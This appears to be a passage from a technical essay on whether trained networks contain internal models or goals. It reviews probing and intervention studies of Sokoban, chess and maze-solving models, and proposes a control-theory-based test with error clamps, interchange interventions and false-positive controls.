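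In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but after further training on a small set of forces, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

The taxi result is the more damaging one for a test based on the internal model principle. A controller only needs to continue a signal, so a network could continue an orbit without any variable for force, just as the oscillator that regulated the room did not represent why the disturbance was a sine wave. But Wonham's version of the principle matches each state of the outside world with one state of the controller. That match fails if two routes to the same corner leave a network in states that lead to different continuations. A probe trained to report the corner might miss this, because it could learn to give the same answer for both states.

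*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore requires more than a decodable belief, which brings its test closer to checking a law of motion. A proposed set of internal states must also reproduce the transitions in held-out data, and altering a state must have the effect expected of that particular state.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards. "Model-free" means the network had no separate module for predicting the results of its actions.

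Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would track, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Linear probes decoded both directions from the network's activations for that square far more accurately than probes that received the visible board. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

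In specially made levels with a short route and a long one, they then altered the activations along the short route to indicate "never" and those at one square to point along the long route. The player solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random directions of similar size. Attempts to make the player push a box the long way succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

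Bush and colleagues count this as planning only if the network also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that it does so is mostly examples. In one, the decoded route first runs straight towards a target, but that route is impossible and a longer one replaces it. They also made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, and the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept computing.

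Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its memory consists of *channels*, which are grids of numbers the size of the board, and many of them each represent movement in one direction. The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and at the targets. Its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, so the weights encode where a push would move the box. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes remain possible, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

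The network compares possible futures in a fairly plain sense, since routes that would fail disappear before the player moves. This comparison also depends on memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of difficult levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. Their account of the weights also let them extend the network's abilities. When they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

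### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the network's run on the original. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. On average, replacing its activations at one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential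 other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

They also found a single connection that often carries information from the square where the second move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

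*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to positions seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, although the effects became much weaker. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if the network compares them. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban evidence is stronger on this point because it includes an account of how the weights extend and reject routes.

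Even a working look-ahead mechanism doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of the same network into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer's activations gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues was still operating in these puzzles, and a probe could decode the player's second move in up to 79% of them. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network output.

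The last layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. When they ran the search that produces the network's training data, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective would have rewarded the move that the network rejected. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

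### A language model in a maze

In the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-20B received a maze as text, with one symbol for each square, and chose one step at a time after reasoning in writing. It chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

Objects that looked like goals did affect the model's behaviour. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. When there was a key but no door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the exit and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

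A nonlinear probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares from the model's activations. Its best accuracy was 75.7%, on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded positions of the agent and its goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones. After the model had finished reasoning, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next step. Before reasoning, a probe identified the first five steps in order 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

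Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given the maps decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong step would also be optimal on an inaccurate map, particularly in open grids, where two of the four directions are often optimal. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real maze better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more steps than the real maze did, but allowing more positions makes any step more likely to count as optimal.

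The interventions were less successful than the probes. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a version of the maze in which they had moved the agent or its goal. Replacing them at a single layer, at the places in the text where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations at all layers, either for the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the text of the grid is close to giving it a different maze. A probe can therefore decode a map, but there is no good evidence yet that the model uses that map to make its choices. The model can also attend to the text of the maze at any time, so it needs an internal map less than the Othello network, which was never given a board.

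### What the models say about goals

| Network | What probes decoded | Effect of altering it | Comparison of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello predictor | Present board | Predicts moves that are legal on the altered board | Not needed for the task |
| Language models given hidden Markov sequences | Belief about the source | Unrelated beliefs make predictions worse | Not needed for the task |
| Sokoban player | Future routes | Takes the longer route | Extends and rejects routes |
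| Chess network | Later moves | Correct first move becomes less likely | Some evidence, mechanism unclear |
| GPT-OSS-20B in a maze | Rough map and next steps | No effect at a single layer | Not established |

Researchers knew in advance what counted as a good result in each of these tasks. Bush and colleagues also had to guess which facts would help a Sokoban player before they could train a probe. Their method can show how a network pursues a known goal, but it doesn't provide candidates when the goal is unknown.

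The Sokoban network comes closest to showing evidence of a goal of its own. Its reward included a penalty of 0.1 per step, so training favoured short solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the route channels don't reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box with a target, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. On ordinary levels, "solve the puzzle" and "solve the puzzle quickly" would predict much the same behaviour, but the mechanism shows that the network ranks routes by something closer to the first goal, with speed as a side effect.

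They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. This is reasonable because the network builds and rejects routes to a target, but its objective is narrow. It starts its backward routes from whatever its first layers register as a target square, so its goal depends on which visual features those layers respond to, much as a thermostat's goal depends on its thermometer. Recolouring an ordinary square to look like a target would help show which features those are.

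The internal model principle doesn't predict any of this, because ordinary Sokoban has no exosystem to model. Nothing moves unless the player moves it, so the routes and the weights that extend them model only the plant. In chess, the opponent's moves are the closest thing to a disturbance, but the opponent isn't an exosystem because it reacts to the player. Jenner and colleagues found that altering the landing square of the opponent's reply had little effect, possibly because the reply was usually obvious. A Sokoban puzzle whose targets moved by a fixed rule, and were sometimes hidden, would give a planning network an outside process to model.

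## What would a test built on the principle measure?

The following procedure is a new proposal, but most of its steps have precedents in work on living cells, trained controllers and game-playing networks:

1. Find a quantity that changes less than it should when something disturbs it.
2. Change the plant and check whether the error still goes to zero.
3. Decode the exosystem's state from the network, and the law by which the decoded state changes.
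4. Hold the network's error input at zero and see whether the decoded state keeps following that law.
5. Alter the decoded state and compare the resulting error with a prediction.
6. Change the class of disturbance and check whether the controller fails where its model says it should.

The room regulator tuned to $\sin 2t$ illustrates the expected result of each step. The room obeys $\dot{x} = -x + bu + \sin 2t$, with $b = 1$ at first. The controller outputs $u = -9x - 20z_2$, where $z_2$ is one of the oscillator's two variables.

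### Finding the quantity and changing the plant

Without control, the disturbance makes the temperature swing with an amplitude of 0.45. With the regulator, the swing dies away, so the temperature passes Powers's test for a controlled variable. For a trained network in a simulator, investigators can measure the expected swing by freezing the network's output and replaying the same disturbance. They can do this for every variable in the plant at once and rank them by how much of the expected change is missing when the network's output is not frozen.

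A network can hold a quantity on target without a model if the disturbance never varies, because a constant offset can cancel it. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) trained small recurrent controllers on families of plants and compared them with other controllers while a disturbance acted on the actuator. One of the others was a conventional design with a constant offset added, to check whether the offset alone explained any improvement. Varying the size and timing of the disturbance from run to run ensures that no constant offset can cancel it every time.

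Next, suppose the heater becomes 50% stronger, so $b = 1.5$. The regulator's error still goes to zero because the oscillator's amplitude shrinks by a third to compensate. A network that measures the disturbance and outputs $u = -\sin 2t$ had no error in the original room, but now it overcorrects. The net input to the room is $-1.5\sin 2t + \sin 2t = -0.5\sin 2t$, which leaves an error of about 0.22. Adding proportional feedback of $-9x$ reduces this to 0.034 but can't remove it.

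This comparison could fail for a network trained on many plants, because the network might learn to estimate the heater's strength and rescale its output. The investigator should therefore change the plant beyond the range used in training, or should also hide the disturbance from the network.

Smaller changes are useful too. In an experiment on human reaching, *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* scaled the effect of people's hand movements on a cursor to 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. Weakening the heater to 40% in the same way would leave the regulator's error at zero, whereas the error under proportional control alone would rise from 0.098 to 0.20.

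### Reading the model and cutting off its input

In the original room, the oscillator settles at $z_1 = -0.025\cos 2t$ and $z_2 = 0.05\sin 2t$. A probe that multiplies $z_2$ by 20 therefore recovers the disturbance. To find the law of motion, the investigator fits a rule that predicts each decoded state from the previous one. If the readings are 0.1 time units apart, the rule's eigenvalues should be about $0.980 \pm 0.199i$, which correspond to a frequency of 2.

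With the stronger heater, the same probe gives an amplitude of 0.67 because the heater needs less input, although the disturbance still has an amplitude of 1. In the network that measures the disturbance, the decoded amplitude would stay at 1, so this apparent mistake helps distinguish the two networks.

Recordings can't distinguish a network that generates this signal from one that copies it, so in step 4 the investigator stops the disturbance and feeds the network an error reading of zero, regardless of the room's temperature. The regulator's oscillator keeps running, so the heater keeps compensating for a disturbance that is no longer there and makes the temperature swing by 0.45. The output of the network that measures the disturbance drops to zero.

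Researchers who study human movement call this an *error clamp*. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* describes an experiment in which people learned to reach while a force pushed on their hands. The experimenters then removed the force and confined the movements to a straight line. People kept pushing against the missing force, and this habit took longer to fade than it had taken to learn. *The decay of motor adaptation to novel movement dynamics reveals an asymmetry* scores such trials by regressing the force people produce on the force that would exactly cancel the disturbance. The same score would work for a network's output.

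A clamp can also distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* simulates people learning a response, unlearning it and then entering a clamp. A model with one learning process predicts no response during the clamp, but a model with a fast and a slow process predicts that the learned response will briefly return.

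The signal's decay rate should also predict the error in normal operation. Suppose the oscillator leaks, with eigenvalues of about $-0.05 \pm 2i$ instead of $\pm 2i$. Under a clamp, its amplitude halves every 14 time units, or a little over four cycles. With the loop closed, the same leak leaves an error of about 0.005. If the network's actual error were much smaller than that, something other than this oscillator would have to be removing it. Thobani suggests that a limited ability to run without input might be enough for an internal model, and the decay rate measures how limited that ability is.

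Clamping the error at zero can mislead, because the network may never have encountered a perfectly steady error. *The Decay of Motor Memories Is Independent of Context Change Detection* raises this problem for people, whose movements suddenly become much less variable when a clamp begins. The experimenters disguised the change by varying the direction of the clamped path from trial to trial by about as much as people's own movements had varied. For a network, an investigator could replace the constant zero with random errors of the usual size.

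### Altering the model

Suppose the investigator holds the oscillator's contribution at $\kappa$ times its normal value while the disturbance continues. The uncancelled part of the disturbance is $(1-\kappa)\sin 2t$, and only proportional feedback opposes it, so the error should have an amplitude of $0.098\,|1-\kappa|$. Erasing the oscillator's contribution ($\kappa = 0$) should give 0.098, halving it 0.049, and reversing it 0.196. The investigator has to keep the change in place, because feedback corrects a single change within two or three time units.

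*Causal abstraction* is a formal framework for experiments of this kind. Under this framework, a network implements a simpler algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Here the algorithm would be an oscillator whose output opposes the disturbance. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines the *alignment* that the investigator has to specify. An alignment divides the network's variables into groups and maps each group onto the values of one variable in the algorithm, except for an optional group of variables that play no part. It is a fully specified coarse-graining. If the investigator fixes it before the decisive experiments, nobody can regroup the states afterwards to make them match the algorithm, as an observer could with the rock on the beach.

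The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*. The investigator runs the network once against $\sin 2t$ and once against $-\sin 2t$, then copies the candidate variables from the second run into the first. If the alignment is right, the controller should act as if the disturbance had been reversed, and the error should be 0.196 for as long as the copying continues.

The result depends heavily on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. The task was to work out who receives an object when, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. The models could not do this, yet with the maps they passed 100%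 of the interchange tests, so much of the structure evidently came from the maps.

Allowing only linear maps (weighted sums) avoids this problem but could exclude some real models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. It also cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using a clearly non-linear code. Failing to find a linear map is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

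Even linear maps can produce false positives. A controller might have an extra oscillator that follows the disturbance but affects nothing, and a separate direction in its activations that changes the heating power. A linear map could combine the two into one variable. Copying that variable from another run would then change the heating as if the controller used the oscillator. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) named such combinations *parasite features* in their paper of that title and found one in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

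The supposed variable was the carried 1 in a sum such as 27 + 64 = 91. Replacing it with the value from a sum without a carry should change the answer to 81. The researchers used a linear map to find two dimensions of the model's activations where this replacement worked well. But when they erased those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% both when nothing was erased and when two random dimensions were erased.

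The same check works for a controller. Erasing the working oscillator should raise the error from zero to 0.098, while erasing the idle one should change nothing. Sutter and colleagues warn that networks can sometimes compensate for erased parts. A regulator with two working oscillators would compensate in this way, so the investigator should also erase all the candidates together.

### Changing the disturbance

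If the network's model is an oscillator with a frequency of 2, the network should do worse against $\sin 3t$ than against $\sin 2t$. For the room regulator, the error against $\sin 3t$ should be about 0.074, only slightly smaller than the 0.096 it would have with its proportional part alone. The network that measures the disturbance doesn't do worse, because it can copy any signal.

| Controller | Error at frequency 2 | With $b = 1.5$ | At frequency 3 | Output under a clamp, with no disturbance |
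|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator and proportional feedback | 0 | 0 | 0.074 | Continues at frequency 2 |
| Measures and cancels | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | Stops |
| Strong feedback, $u = -99x$ | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 | Stops |
| Adaptive oscillator, once adjusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | Continues at the latest frequency |

The last row is an exception to the prediction. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) combines an internal model with a rule that adjusts the model's parameters, building on earlier designs for sums of sine waves with unknown frequencies. After a switch from $\sin 2t$ to $\sin 3t$, an adaptive controller's error should rise and then disappear, while the frequency decoded from its state moves from 2 to 3.

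Good performance at new frequencies doesn't show how a network achieves it. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) tested a trained policy, without retraining it, on 100 simulated disturbances of random size and frequency. The policy still tracked its target well, and its compensating signal oscillated with the disturbance. But any controller that cancels an oscillation has to produce one, so the signal isn't evidence of an internal model. Cutting off the policy's input would show whether it had adjusted such a model or was just reacting to the input.

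A test could also compare predictable and unpredictable disturbances. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, people followed a target along an unpredictable path that combined 15 sine waves, and they lagged much further behind it than people do when following a single sine wave. A network that relies on a model should likewise do worse when the signal is unpredictable, whereas a network that relies on strong feedback should have about the same error with either kind of signal.

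### Networks that ought to fail

The procedure needs networks that regulate nothing, to show how often such networks pass. The simplest are untrained ones. A recurrent network with random weights can hold traces of its recent inputs, so a probe may well recover a disturbance from it.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* made comparisons of this kind and is the published work that comes closest to carrying out several of the test's steps. After a small disturbance, the trained networks returned to their cycles, while the random ones drifted away. The researchers also compared how the cycles and the agents' paths were arranged, and found correlations above 0.7 in all ten dimensions they examined. For a random network made to output the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three dimensions.

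The researchers then altered the memory of agents in a maze. When they set the best-matched dimensions to suit the maze and randomised all the others, the agents typically reached the exit in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 for agents that had to explore. Randomising only the best-matched dimensions removed the advantage. This is good evidence that the agents use those dimensions, but not that the agents contain an internal model, because the researchers did not test whether a cycle continues without repeated observations.

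Networks trained only to predict serve as a second kind of control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studied recurrent networks that imitate a random source. Silencing a few "kick neurons" stopped the networks from switching between states, but silencing the inputs from unrelated neurons did not. Silencing can therefore change the output of a network that has no plant, so step 5 should measure the error in the plant, not just a change in the network's output.

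A network trained to copy a controller's actions would be a poor choice here because, like the copy that Ger and Barak trained, it might regulate as soon as it was connected to the plant.

If the disturbance always starts at the same point in its cycle, a network can learn a fixed timetable of outputs, and a probe can predict the disturbance from the time alone. Randomising the starting point makes a fixed timetable useless. To check whether a probe reads more than the time, an investigator can adapt a method from a study of language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by reading only a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled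 the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled counterparts. For a controller, the investigator would shuffle disturbance values among runs at the same time step.

This extends an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to report it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. A similar control task for a controller could assign each combination of size and timing a random false signal for the probe to report.

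Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random labels. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network can't already encode the information needed for a random task.

Arghal and colleagues used another check when they decoded a language model's plans for a maze. If the probe were solving the maze itself, a larger probe should have done consistently better. But after the model had finished reasoning, their two-layer probe outperformed the four-layer one.

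It is equally important to try the test on controllers that ought to pass, since a test that missed a known model would be useless. The adaptive designs are obvious candidates. *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the disturbance generator is learned from data. The generator is *contractive*, meaning that the effects of different starting states fade. Under a clamp it would probably lose the signal eventually, so a test that required the signal to continue indefinitely would reject it.

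### How much a positive result is worth

The behavioural steps show whether a network regulates a quantity under the conditions tested. Finding a model inside the network is evidence about whether it also does so under the untested conditions in the class. An investigator can weigh this evidence with Bayes' rule.

Suppose 20 out of 100 networks regulate a quantity against a whole class of disturbances, and all 20 contain a model of that class. If 40 of the other 80 also contain one, 20 of the 60 networks with a model regulate the quantity, so finding a model in a network raises the probability that the network regulates the quantity from 0.2 to 0.33. If only 4 of the other 80 contain one, 20 of the 24 networks with a model regulate the quantity, and the probability rises to 0.83.

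Real tests will miss some internal models and wrongly pass some networks. For illustration, suppose 20 of 100 networks are regulators, and a test detects 16 of them but wrongly passes 4 of the other 80. A pass then raises the probability that a network is a regulator from 0.2 to 0.8, and a failure lowers it to 0.05.

Estimating the rate of false positives takes many networks. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* trained each learned controller from 20 random starting points, because comparisons based on only a few are unreliable. If 20 networks that regulate nothing all fail the test, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, even if the test detected every regulator, a network that passed would have only a 0.64 probability of being one. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. The networks must also resemble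 the non-regulators that an investigator is likely to meet, because using only untrained networks would make the test look better than it is.

### Goals the procedure would miss

A network that heads for the exit of a maze and stops there has no lasting disturbance to cancel. The theorem describes what a controller does in the long run, so it doesn't cover goals that a system reaches only once. An investigator could require the network to stay at the exit while something pushes it away, but that would be a different task, which the network may never have learned.

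A test run under one instruction supports conclusions only about that instruction. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the prompt told the language model where to go, and a different prompt would have given it a different target. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that aren't in its instructions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model went after useless keys because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That tendency might persist across prompts, but the test would not detect it, because being drawn to keys isn't regulation.

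Finally, a goal may be inactive throughout the test. For example, a heating controller may have frost protection that switches on below 5°C. If every test keeps the room between 15 and 25°C, the frost protection produces no resistance to measure. Any integrator that belongs to it stays at one value, so the data can't be used to train a probe to detect it. Cooling the room to 4°C would reveal the goal, but an investigator would have to think of trying that.
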